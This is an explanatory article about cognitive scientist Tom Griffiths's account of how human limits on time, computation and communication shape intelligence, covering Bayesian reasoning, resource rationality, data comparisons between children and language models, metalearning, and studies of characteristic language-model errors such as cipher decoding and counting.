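# Tom Griffiths on how AI differs from human intelligence

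## Who Tom Griffiths is and how he explains minds

Tom Griffiths is a cognitive scientist at Princeton University who uses mathematics from computer science and statistics to explain how people learn, reason and decide. He is a professor of psychology and computer science. He directs the Computational Cognitive Science Lab, which studies human thought, and the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, which provides staff and computing power to AI projects across the university. In a 2020 paper and many interviews since, he has argued that limits on time, computation and communication shaped human intelligence, and that AI systems, which lack those limits, will be intelligent in a different way.

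Griffiths grew up in Perth, Western Australia. According to Princeton University's profile *Tom Griffiths is decoding intelligence*, illness kept him out of school for two years from age 13, and he spent much of that time in text-based online games whose advanced players could reprogram the game world. He taught himself probability theory by writing simulations of gaming strategies. At university he chose psychology, where he thought the basic questions were still open. A chapter in a philosophy book later introduced him to neural networks, systems of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. He was amazed that mathematics could describe a mind. He earned his doctorate at Stanford and later directed the Institute of Cognitive and Brain Sciences at Berkeley before moving to Princeton.

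General readers know him for *Algorithms to Live By*, written with Brian Christian, which applies computer science to everyday decisions, such as when to stop searching and settle for what one has found. He published two more books about a week apart in early 2026. *The Laws of Thought* is a general-audience history of attempts to describe thinking mathematically. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, written with Falk Lieder and Frederick Callaway, is more academic and deals with how a mind should use its limited capacity.

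Griffiths has given his views on AI in essays and interviews over a decade. He wrote two essays for the online magazine Edge, *Brains And Other Thinking Machines* (2015) and *Aerodynamics For Cognition* (August 2017). AI Impacts, a research group, published *Conversation with Tom Griffiths* in September 2016. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) is the paper with the full argument. He discussed AI on the psychology podcast Speaking of Psychology in July 2023. In 2026 he appeared on *Me, Myself, and AI* (20 January), Mindscape (9 February), SuperDataScience (24 February), Brain Inspired (11 March), unSILOed (30 March) and Inner Cosmos. The Guardian published his essay *Will human minds still be special in an age of AI?* on 3 May that year.

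### Starting from the problem

Griffiths works within a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr laid out in *Vision* (1982). Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system, such as a brain or a computer. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the procedure the system actually follows, which may only approximate the ideal. The implementation level covers the physical machinery, such as neurons or silicon.

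A fielder running to catch a fly ball has to reach the place where it will land by the time it lands. The ideal solution, supplied by physics, is to calculate the ball's trajectory. In an example that Griffiths borrows from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, fielders do something easier. They fix their eyes on the ball and run so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, which brings them to the ball without any calculation. This rule belongs to the algorithmic level. The fielder carries it out with retinas, neurons and leg muscles, but a robot could follow the same rule with a camera, a chip and motors.

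Griffiths usually starts with the problem a mind has to solve, and he defends this approach with a comparison his opponents like to use. People who doubt that AI researchers can learn from psychology point out that jets work nothing like birds, and that copying birds held aviation back. Griffiths replied in 2016 that birds and jets face the same physical problem under the same laws of aerodynamics, so studying wings can teach principles that also apply to jets. He wants equivalent principles for intelligence and expects to find them in the abstract problems that minds solve. He partly agrees with the critics. He said on SuperDataScience that once engineers have the basic principles, they need faster engines, and nobody learns to build those by watching birds.

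Griffiths also starts with the problem because one description of it covers all the procedures that could solve it. A brain may use several of these procedures in different places, so he doubts that anyone will find the single way in which the brain reasons about uncertainty. On Mindscape he said he expected the same principles to hold even for "aliens that we haven't met yet".

The best evidence for such generality is a result the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. He showed that the more different two objects seem to a person or an animal, the less likely they are to apply what they learned about one to the other, and that this likelihood falls along a regular curve. As the American Scientist review *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026) notes, this holds for humans, rats and pigeons. The evidence is impressive, but all three are vertebrates that have to learn within a short life, so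 we can't conclude from it what holds for machines.

To apply the method in the lab, researchers write a task as a mathematical problem, work out the ideal solution and then check what people do. A typical question asks people to choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Earlier theories of such choices were based on a couple of hundred problems that psychologists had given to undergraduates. Griffiths's group collected answers online to more than 10,000 problems.

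### Three kinds of mathematics

*The Laws of Thought* follows three mathematical traditions. The oldest is logic. In the seventeenth century Leibniz tried to turn Aristotle's arguments into arithmetic by giving each term a set of numbers, so that one class would contain another if the numbers divided evenly. The scheme worked for only some arguments, and he never fixed it. George Boole succeeded in the nineteenth century with a different algebra, in which multiplying *X* by *Y* gives the things that are both *X* and *Y*. In the 1950s logic gave psychologists their first precise way to write theories about thoughts, which no one can observe directly.

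Logic was poorly suited to describing ordinary concepts. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people have no strict definition of "furniture". An armchair clearly counts, but a rug might not. Psychologists responded by treating concepts as points in a space, with the armchair close to the centre of "furniture" and the rug further out. Neural networks gave them a way to compute with these points, because a position in a space is a list of numbers, and a network turns one list of numbers into another.

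Probability theory is the third tradition, and Griffiths presents it as an extension of logic. If *P* and *Q* can each be true or false, there are four possible worlds. A logician uses evidence to rule out worlds, and accepts *Q* once it is true in every world that remains. Someone using probability also assigns each world a number for how strongly they believe in it, and adjusts those numbers as evidence arrives. This makes it possible to reason when the evidence is consistent with several worlds, as when someone interprets a noisy sentence or guesses at a friend's motives. Griffiths calls these problems inductive, in contrast to deductive ones such as 2 + 3, where the question contains everything needed for the answer.

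On Mindscape, Griffiths placed logic and probability at Marr's computational level because they define good solutions. He placed neural networks at the algorithmic level, as a way to approximate those solutions, with brains or silicon chips implementing the networks. Ordinary Working Grammarian's *Book Notice* (2026) instead interprets the book as putting neural networks at the implementation level. This slip is easy to make because earlier in the interview Griffiths had introduced neural networks while talking about how thought can exist in a physical system.

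Griffiths holds that theories at different levels can all be right as long as they are compatible. The American Scientist reviewer agrees that all three frameworks "have their place in understanding how we think" and has only praise for the book, but does not examine the harder question of whether the three fit together. The Transmitter, in *Tom Griffiths describes how neural networks, logic and probability theory together explain cognition*, summarizes the book as arguing that the three together are enough to explain mind and brain. Griffiths was more cautious with Carroll. He thinks cognitive scientists have made good progress on the abstract principles, and that most of the open questions are about how those principles connect to the networks that approximate them.

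### Bayes' rule and the orangutan

The central tool on the probability side is Bayes' rule, which Griffiths explains with Edgar Allan Poe's story *The Murders in the Rue Morgue*. Witnesses heard a voice in a language none of them could identify. There were tufts of orange hair at the scene, and the killer had come in through a high window that was very hard to reach. From these clues, the detective, Dupin, concludes that the culprit is an orangutan.

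No single clue proves it. Bayes' rule gives the weight that each one deserves:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *d* is the data. The prior, *P(h)*, is the degree of belief in the hypothesis before seeing the data. The formula multiplies the prior by *P(d | h)*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses so that the results add up to 1. The result is the posterior, *P(h | d)*, the degree of belief after seeing the data.

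The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose the culprit is either a human or an orangutan, and Dupin starts by giving the orangutan one chance in 10,000. Suppose also that the clues are independent given who the culprit is.

| Clue | Probability if human | Probability if orangutan | Belief in the orangutan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High window | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Unknown language | 0.02 | 0.8 | 26% |
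| Orange hair | 0.01 | 0.5 | 95% |

For the window clue, the orangutan scores 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 and the human scores 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999. The orangutan's share of the total is 0.9%, which becomes the prior for the next clue. The orangutan is now about 90 times more credible than before but still looks absurd. All three clues are needed to overcome such a low prior.

A detective who began at one in ten million would end at about 2% on the same clues. Another, who began at one in a hundred because they knew a neighbour kept an orangutan, would end at about 99.9%. The two detectives differ in their inductive bias, which Griffiths, following the usage in machine learning, defines as anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. A prior is one way to write down such a bias, but the term also covers the design of a neural network, which affects what the network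 learns even if nobody has given it any explicit beliefs.

"Bias" in this sense is not a defect, because a learner with little data needs strong and fairly accurate expectations. In the 2015 essay, Griffiths described two ways to misread the world. A learner can trust preconceptions too much, like someone who knows the French *gâteau* (cake) and assumes the Spanish *gato* (cat) means the same thing. Or a learner can trust the data too much, like someone who decides that a colleague hated an idea when the colleague had only been up all night with a sick child. The right balance between preconceptions and data depends on how much data there is.

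For example, people assume that a cause makes its effect much more likely and that it nearly always works. Griffiths points out that with these assumptions, a few observations are enough to spot a causal link. Standard statistical tests assume less and need more data. But a bias towards one kind of answer makes others harder to reach, so a person with these expectations will be slower to notice a cause that works only now and then.

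Such expectations can be learned. When an adult interprets a sentence, most of the relevant priors come from earlier learning. A child learning a first language draws on both innate predispositions and what it has learned about the world outside language.

### The puzzle of the two departments

Griffiths has two offices fifteen minutes apart on foot, and he jokes that his view of human cognition changes on the way. Psychologists have spent decades cataloguing human error, especially in the tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed how rules of thumb lead people into systematic mistakes. Computer scientists, however, regard people as the best example of what they are trying to build, and Griffiths asks how both views can be right.

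His answer is resource rationality, the view that a mind is rational if it makes the best use of its limited time and computation. These limits force people to take shortcuts, which produce the errors that psychologists record. The same limits have made people very good at getting results from little computation, the ability that impresses computer scientists. The idea comes from AI research by Stuart Russell and Eric Horvitz, who asked how a machine with finite computing power should reason.

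In the classical account, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. What it costs to work this out does not matter. Griffiths's 2020 paper moves the choice back a step, from the action to the thinking that comes before it. The agent should choose the computation *c* that gives the largest value of

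$$\max_{a}\, E_{p_c(x \mid a)}\big[u(x)\big] - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

In this expression, *a* is an action, *x* is an outcome and *u(x)* is its utility. $p_c(x \mid a)$ is that computation's estimate of the probability of *x* given *a*. The expression takes the expected utility of the best action the computation can identify and subtracts the cost of the computation. The estimates have to be sound, because otherwise a computation that merely made the agent overoptimistic would score well.

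In the fielder example, again with invented numbers, suppose a catch is worth 10 points. Calculating the trajectory would succeed 98% of the time but use 4 points' worth of time and attention, for a net value of 5.8. The gaze rule succeeds 90% of the time and uses half a point's worth, for a net value of 8.5. The rational fielder therefore uses the gaze rule, even though it means dropping more balls.

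Griffiths and Lieder have applied this reasoning to a well-known bias. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overestimate the risk of plane crashes and shark attacks. Suppose someone deciding whether to fly can consider only a few possible outcomes. If outcomes came to mind in proportion to their probability, a crash would almost never be among them, but when it was, the person's estimate of whether flying is worthwhile would change drastically. Griffiths reports that, mathematically, the estimate is steadier if extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants. The exaggerated fear of sharks is then a side effect of a sensible way to decide. Teaching people the exact method will therefore do little good where it takes too much effort to use, and changing their surroundings may help more.

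The weak point of this approach is that psychologists can't directly measure how much effort a thought takes. A theorist who chooses that amount after seeing the behaviour can make almost any mistake look rational. The shark result partly has this problem, because psychologists knew about the bias long before anyone derived it. A harder test is whether people think more when it helps more. Griffiths's lab has used millions of online chess games to study whether players think more in more difficult positions, and whether they use that effort well.

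Calculation also takes more effort for some kinds of thinkers than for others. If calculating the ball's path took only a tenth of a point off a robot's score, the robot would net 9.7. The gaze rule could never earn it more than 9, so the robot would be making a mistake if it used the fielder's shortcut.

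## Why different limits should produce a different intelligence

Griffiths applies the reasoning about the robot fielder to intelligence as a whole. In the 2020 paper he starts from the premise that the problems a mind has to solve shape it. He argues that all human problems share three limits. People have little time to learn because they die, each person has a single brain that can't be enlarged, and people can't copy what is in one brain into another. Engineers can usually design a machine so that at least one of these limits doesn't apply, so Griffiths treats human problems as a small subset of those a machine might face. He concludes that AI systems can be intelligent and still lack traits people consider part of intelligence.

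### Time, computation and communication

A person could not survive thousands of encounters with tigers while learning to recognize them, and even a safe life contains well under a million hours of experience. People therefore need strong expectations that let them learn from a few examples. Lifespan also affects how long it is worth exploring. What a person finds out early can improve many later decisions, so it makes sense to try things out in childhood and to rely on what one knows in old age. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, practised for the equivalent of many human lifetimes, so its builders could make up for weak expectations with more games.

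The limit on computation forces people to break problems into parts. Griffiths argues that a mind with enough computing power would never need a subgoal, because it could plan all the way to the end. One of his examples is the Rubik's cube, which a computer can solve from any scrambled state in at most 20 moves, while the fastest human solvers take about 50. Human solvers work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and memorize a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves. Their methods fit in a short booklet, whereas Griffiths describes the computer's solution as a gigantic lookup table without much structure.

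The Rubik's cube example supports a difference between human and machine solutions, but it doesn't show that machines can do without subgoals. The cube has about 43 quintillion configurations, far too many to store. The team that proved in 2010 that 20 moves are always enough sorted them into about two billion groups and searched for solutions group by group. Fast solving programs first bring the cube into a restricted set of positions and then solve it from there. Reaching that set is a subgoal, though not one that a person would think of. Go is a better example. Experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could see no goal behind them, when the program had picked those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later.

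People also can't transfer what they know directly, so they communicate by "making weird honking noises or wiggling our fingers on a keyboard", as Griffiths put it on SuperDataScience. He regards language as a way to get closer to copying information between brains, and teaching as a way to give learners the most useful examples when time is short. Writing lets knowledge outlive its author. Science and companies let people divide work that no single brain could do. Engineers can copy what one AI system has learned into another, so he sees no reason why AI should need any of these.

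To explain how a society can know more than its members, Griffiths borrows an algorithm called the particle filter. As with Dupin's clues, the belief after one observation becomes the prior for the next:

$$P(h \mid d_1,\ldots,d_n) \propto P(d_n \mid h)\,P(h \mid d_1,\ldots,d_{n-1})$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Now suppose that nobody does this calculation and each person believes just one theory. In a village of 100, to use invented numbers, 20 people believe theory A and 80 believe theory B. Then an event occurs that had a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. If young people choose whom to learn from in proportion to the probability that each elder's theory gave the event, A gets a weight of 20 × 0.8 = 16 and B gets 80 × 0.2 = 16. The next generation splits about evenly, which matches the 50% that Bayes' rule gives for theory A when its prior is 20%.

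Griffiths acknowledges that all vertebrates share the three limits, which weakens the argument as an account of what makes humans special. A pigeon also has a short life, a small brain and no way to copy its memories, but pigeons have no schools. The limits may explain why a species whose members build on each other's knowledge needs something like language, but they can't explain why humans became such a species and pigeons didn't.

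### How big the data gap is

Griffiths's favourite evidence for the limit on time is the amount of text used to train language models. By his account, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens. Someone talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would produce about 79 million words a year, and would need about 5,000 years to produce that much. In his 2026 interviews, he gives a range of 5,000 to 50,000 years, compared with five for a child.

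Newer models exceed the top of that range. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The estimate for children also needs correcting, because they don't hear speech continuously for five years. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50 million words by age five, when children process syntax much as adults do. At 150 words a minute, that is three hours a day, or less than eight months of continuous speech.

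| Learner | Words or tokens | Years of continuous speech | Multiple of the child's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at age five | 50 million | 0.6 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 400 billion | 5,100 | 8,000 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 457,000 | 720,000 |

The table counts each token as a word, as Griffiths does. Tokens are often shorter than words, and if they average three quarters of a word, the figures for both models fall by a quarter.

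Both corrections widen the gap, but it is less clear what the gap measures. A language model's training text also teaches it chemistry, law, programming and dozens of languages, which no five-year-old knows. The child learns from much more than words. Griffiths said on Mindscape that evolution, experience of the world and the use of language to get things done all help make up the missing 4,995 years. He counts all of this as inductive bias "broadly construed". If only the words count as data, then having seen a dog is a bias that helps a child learn the word "dog", so the missing years don't measure how much knowledge is innate.

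### Giving a machine a child's share of words

A fairer comparison would train a machine on as much language as a child hears. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to build the best language model from at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Griffiths told Carroll that language models support the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that a learner without strong constraints can't work out a language from what a child hears. If Griffiths is right, the models in this competition should learn language less well than children do.

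They come close to human performance on basic grammar. The usual test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score around 90%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries were comparable on this test to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), which had vastly more training data.

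The models do much worse on constructions that children seldom hear. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first one would get "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" Models trained on conversations with children don't reliably follow this rule. In another study that Bazin and colleagues review, models barely beat chance at forming questions, and increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. Models also struggle to understand what a speaker implies. Charpentier and colleagues describe work by Raha Askari and others in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at this.

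The competition gives the machines some advantages over children. Its larger track allows twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, and a model may go through them ten times. Much of the text comes from books, subtitles and Wikipedia, and its grammar is often richer than what parents use with a toddler. But the machines lack a child's experience of the world, and attempts to supply some of it have done little so far. In 2025, only one team entered a model trained on pictures as well as text. It scored below the organizers' baselines, which they blame partly on the design of that track. Feedback from a larger "teacher" model was less effective than ordinary text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) invited entries for a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese.

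Griffiths's claim therefore holds up, but more narrowly than the figure of 5,000 years suggests. A network can learn most of the basic grammar that these tests cover from a child-sized amount of text, but not yet the rarer rules or how to use language as a child does. Bazin and colleagues also caution Chomsky's side that the failure of current models doesn't prove that a learner needs innate knowledge of grammar.

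### Learning how to learn

Griffiths's lab tries to fill the gap by metalearning, which trains a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. The connections in a neural network need some initial strengths, called weights, and engineers usually set them at random. A method called model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, looks for better ones. In its inner loop, copies of the network start from the same weights, and each learns one task from a little data. The outer loop checks how well the copies did and adjusts the starting weights so that the next copies will learn better. If each copy takes a single step of learning, the outer loop minimizes

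$$\sum_t \mathrm{error}_t\big(w - \alpha\,\nabla \mathrm{error}_t(w)\big)$$

Here *w* stands for the starting weights and *t* for a task. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the error on that task rises fastest, so the copy's weights move the opposite way. α sets the size of the step. The large brackets hold the copy's weights after learning, and the sum adds up the errors that the copies still make.

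A network with one weight illustrates the idea. Suppose the best weight is 4 for one task and 6 for another, the error is the squared distance from the best weight, and one learning step covers half the distance to it (α = 0.25). If the weight starts at 0, the copies reach 2 and 3, for a total error of 4 + 9 = 13. If it starts at 5, they reach 4.5 and 5.5, for a total error of 0.5. The outer loop therefore settles on 5, which isn't the best weight for either task but is close enough to both that the network can learn either one well in a single step.

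Griffiths compares the inner loop to learning within one life and the outer loop to evolution, which tunes a species for the problems its members will face. The comparison only works if the amount of data in the inner loop is fixed, because a learner that can always get more data has little need for a good starting point.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used MAML to give a network the prior of a Bayesian model. The model defines artificial languages by rules such as "one or more copies of AB", which allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. English has a similar pattern in "under the vase on the table in the library". The prior favours languages with short definitions. The researchers had the network metalearn from many languages drawn from this prior, then tested it on 56 new ones. It needed almost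 as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The network learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

The researchers then tried a harder test, real language, training both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, about a sixth of what a five-year-old has heard. On perplexity, a measure of how poorly a network predicts the next word, the metalearned network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The difference was larger when data were scarce. Small networks trained on a thirty-second of the text scored 51.2 with metalearning and 57.4 without it. The metalearned network also handled deeply nested sentences better, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". One would expect this,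 because inductive bias matters most where the data give little guidance. But the artificial languages had at most ten symbols, while the English text had a vocabulary of 17,096, so the network's bias can't have been much like a child's.

The study appeared in Nature Communications in 2025. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes what it shows. Well and colleagues object that MAML supplies a favourable starting point and not a prior, because nothing in the later training holds the network to its initial expectations. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. With more passes, the network fitted its examples more closely but did worse on new strings. Well and colleagues also tested it on a language in which every string is a run of As followed by the same number of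 Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the network could tell where a string should end only if it had no more than 38 As. The Bayesian model had learned the rule itself, which works at any length.

The objection about priors is partly about terminology. Griffiths calls the method a "soft bias" that starts the network near a solution, and his definition of inductive bias includes starting weights. The overfitting is more serious, since a child doesn't get worse at grammar by hearing the same sentences again. Researchers can evidently transfer useful expectations into a network, but they haven't shown that these expectations last through long training or that they greatly narrow the gap with children.

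### Two paths for AI design

Griffiths thinks developers can either keep building the most capable systems they can and accept that AI will grow less like human intelligence, or try to give AI human-like biases.

"Scaling is much easier than engineering inductive bias," Griffiths said, referring to the expectations a learning system brings to its data. Until about 2012, engineers built in those expectations by choosing by hand which features of the data the system should use. Then a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by learning its own features from a large collection of pictures. The field has since relied on weak biases and a great deal of data. The drawback is that AI may solve problems in ways that people can't follow, and may do well on one problem and fail on a similar one.

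Human-like biases should make AI easier to understand and reduce the data and energy that training takes. But researchers are still working out which biases people have and how to build them in. A system with such biases would also be less likely to find solutions that people miss, which Griffiths regards as both a plus and a minus. People are bad at many things, and he would like AI to make up for some of them. Whether to build in human-like biases probably depends on the job. An AI tutor has to anticipate how a student will misunderstand an explanation, while a program that searches for new drugs doesn't need to think like a chemist.

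### The limits that machines face

Griffiths overstated his case on SuperDataScience when he said that AI systems "are not subject to any of those constraints". Developers never have as many chips or as much electricity for training as they could use, and the supply of good text is finite. A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so an AI system working on a long task has to select what to keep, much as a person does when taking notes.

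Griffiths is more careful in the 2020 paper. He points out that data are scarce in particle physics and cosmology for people and machines alike, that a self-driving car has limited time to make decisions, and that users may abandon software that is slow to learn their habits. He expects AI to be more like people in such cases. Few machines face all three limits at once, because engineers seldom need a self-contained device that carries its own power and does many different things in real time. His example of a machine that would face all three is a space probe, which has little power to spare and only a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth.

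Teams of AI agents often work together by sending each other written messages, since one agent doesn't automatically know what another has just found out. This fits Griffiths's claim that AI needs language and teaching only if its agents are closed off from one another. But these agents are less closed off than people are. A newborn child has none of its parents' knowledge, while copies of one model share everything it learned in training, so their messages only have to cover what has happened since.

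### Whether the solutions could converge anyway

Even very different limits might lead to similar solutions. Griffiths's own comparison of birds and jets suggests this, because it relies on the same problem having the same underlying principles. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. They compared models trained on text with models trained on pictures, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representation of which things are alike matched those of the vision models. They think this happens because both kinds of model are learning about the same world, and more capable models have fewer good ways to represent it. The match was still slight, at about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remainder was noise or a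 real difference.

There is also evidence that language models resemble people. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found that models can predict how the brain responds to language even when their training is limited to a realistic amount for a developing child. Some of the resemblance therefore doesn't depend on thousands of years' worth of text. But a model can predict the brain's responses without working the way the brain does.

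Griffiths can accept much convergence, because he expects the same abstract principles to hold for any intelligent system. He predicts differences mostly in the procedures such systems use. On Mindscape he said that a language model and a five-year-old may look alike from the outside even though the model has found "a very weird solution from our perspective". He could also reply that language models learn from text that people wrote under human limits. That text is full of subgoals, explanations and categories that suit a human brain, and a model trained to predict it will pick them up whatever its own limits are.

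A system that learns without human examples is a better test. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later came to prefer variations that were new to human players. It reached some human solutions from the rules alone, without the human limits on practice, so different limits don't by themselves guarantee that a system will learn something different.

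## What language models get wrong, and whether AI could surpass people at everything

Griffiths's most direct evidence that language models differ from people comes from the mistakes the models make. He expects a system to carry traces of the problem that shaped it, even when people use it for something else. The human spine, for example, evolved in animals that walked on four legs, so walking upright strains it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which Griffiths co-wrote, applied this reasoning to language models. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next token in text from the internet, but people ask them to do arithmetic or write programs. The researchers predicted that a model would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

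### How probability affects a question with one answer

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers, *owl* becomes *bjy* and *own* becomes *bja*. Each coded message has exactly one solution, which anyone can find by counting along the alphabet.

A language model's task is to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

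$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input. The second is the prior, the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong solution and the prior wouldn't matter. But a network that has learned the cipher from examples seldom rules out any solution completely, so the prior helps decide between them.

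Suppose a model has to decode *bjy*, the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and must choose between *owl* and *own*. To use invented numbers, let *own* be 1,000 times as probable as *owl* in that position. A model that is uncertain about the cipher might give *bjy* a probability of 0.9 if the word is *owl* and 0.05 if it is *own*. Multiplying these by the words' relative probabilities gives *owl* a score of 0.9 and *own* a score of 50, so the model answers *own*. A better model might lower the 0.05 to 0.0001, which reduces the score for *own* to 0.1, so it answers *owl*. The better model has the same prior and makes fewer mistakes only because it is more certain about the cipher, so it would still fail on a strange enough sentence.

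GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did answer "own" when the researchers gave it this sentence in code. It also turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others". People have a milder form of the same habit, which is why proofreading is hard. McCoy and colleagues' analysis is at Marr's computational level. They predict only which errors an imperfect solution will produce, and don't claim that a model carries out the multiplication.

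### Ciphers, counting and acronyms

To test the prediction, the researchers needed answers that differed in probability but took the same steps to work out. They began with 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

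With a less common cipher, the prior could determine the entire output. When the shift was 10, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message. It decoded a sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be".

Griffiths's usual example is counting. GPT-4 is more likely to count the letters in a string correctly if there are 30 than if there are 29, because the number 30 appears more often online. The researchers tested the models on lists of every length from 1 to 100. Longer lists are harder to count, but larger numbers are also rarer in text. To separate the two explanations, the researchers picked out numbers that were much more common than their neighbours, and compared accuracy on those with accuracy on the numbers one or two away. The average length was the same in both groups, but the models still did much better on the common numbers.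 A model that tends to answer 30 will be right whenever there are 30 items, even if it hasn't counted them.

GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It could form a word from the first letters of seven other words 76% of the time, but from their second letters only 3% of the time. It scored 80% at sorting words into alphabetical order and 32% at sorting them into reverse order. It scored 82% at sorting numbers into ascending order and 80% at sorting them into descending order, which are mentioned about equally often in text. This last comparison is the most convincing because it shows that GPT-4 didn't simply have trouble doing things backwards.

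McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that it can't do the harder ones. They mostly asked models to answer straight away, though they knew that models do better when they work step by step.

### What changed with reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

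| Test | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding improbable sentences | 13% | 47% |
| Decoding probable sentences | 51% | 92% |
| Joining second letters | 3% | 99.9% |
| Joining first letters | 76% | 100% |

The acronym problem had almost disappeared, although o1 still used far more reasoning tokens on second letters than on first letters. On the cipher, o1 did much better than GPT-4 with both kinds of sentence, but its scores on the two kinds still differed by 45 percentage points. Sorting seemed solved until the researchers made it harder by using only words beginning with *i*. o1 then did better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

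The researchers suggested adding components that don't involve probability, such as a module that runs Python code, and developers have since done much the same. Griffiths said on SuperDataScience in February 2026 that models were still sensitive to the probability of the answer, though the effect was "a little bit attenuated". He gave no figures for current models, so the size of the remaining effect is unclear. He added that a model in a chat interface will now often write code to check its answer. He compared this to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders had to add a structure around long lists of if-then rules to make the rules work together. A system with such additions can avoid the mistake even if its network is still biased.

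### Digits or quantities

Another weakness comes from learning about numbers through text, where 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, including Griffiths, had six models rate how similar two numbers are, for every pair from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of digits that one has to change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. The other measure reflects people's sense of quantity, in which 1 and 2 seem further apart than 101 and 102. Apart from a tiny adjustment to allow for zero, it is

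$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\text{smaller number}}{\text{larger number}}$$

The number 785 is closer to 685 than to 791 by edit distance, because it differs from 685 in one digit and from 791 in two. But it is closer to 791 by quantity, with a distance of 1 − 785/791 = 0.008, compared with 1 − 685/785 = 0.127 for 685.

The models' ratings reflected both quantity and edit distance. On average, quantity alone accounted for about 61% of the variation, edit distance alone for 21%, and the two together for 73%. When the researchers labelled the numbers as integers, the digits still influenced the ratings, but less.

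A blended rating isn't wrong, since "similar" can mean either thing, so the researchers also set a problem with a right answer. Someone needs a compound at 785 parts per million and must choose the closer of two test tubes, one at 685 and one at 791. Over thousands of such questions, Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, chose the wrong tube 37% of the time. With five-digit numbers it was wrong 47% of the time, hardly better than chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong on 0.02% of the three-digit questions and 0.41% of the five-digit ones.

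GPT-4o made the fewest errors of the six models, yet edit distance accounted for about 36% of the variation in its similarity ratings, well above the average. A model can evidently represent numbers in a way people would find odd and still make the right decision. Marjieh and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which they thought might judge similarity quite differently.

### Whether intelligence is like height

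Both studies help explain jagged intelligence, in which a system is very good at one task but fails at another that looks similar or easier. A person who knows a cipher can decode a strange sentence almost as easily as an ordinary one, and finds it far easier to choose the nearer of two numbers than to write a sonnet. For a language model, difficulty also depends on what its training text contained, so a person's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where the model will fail.

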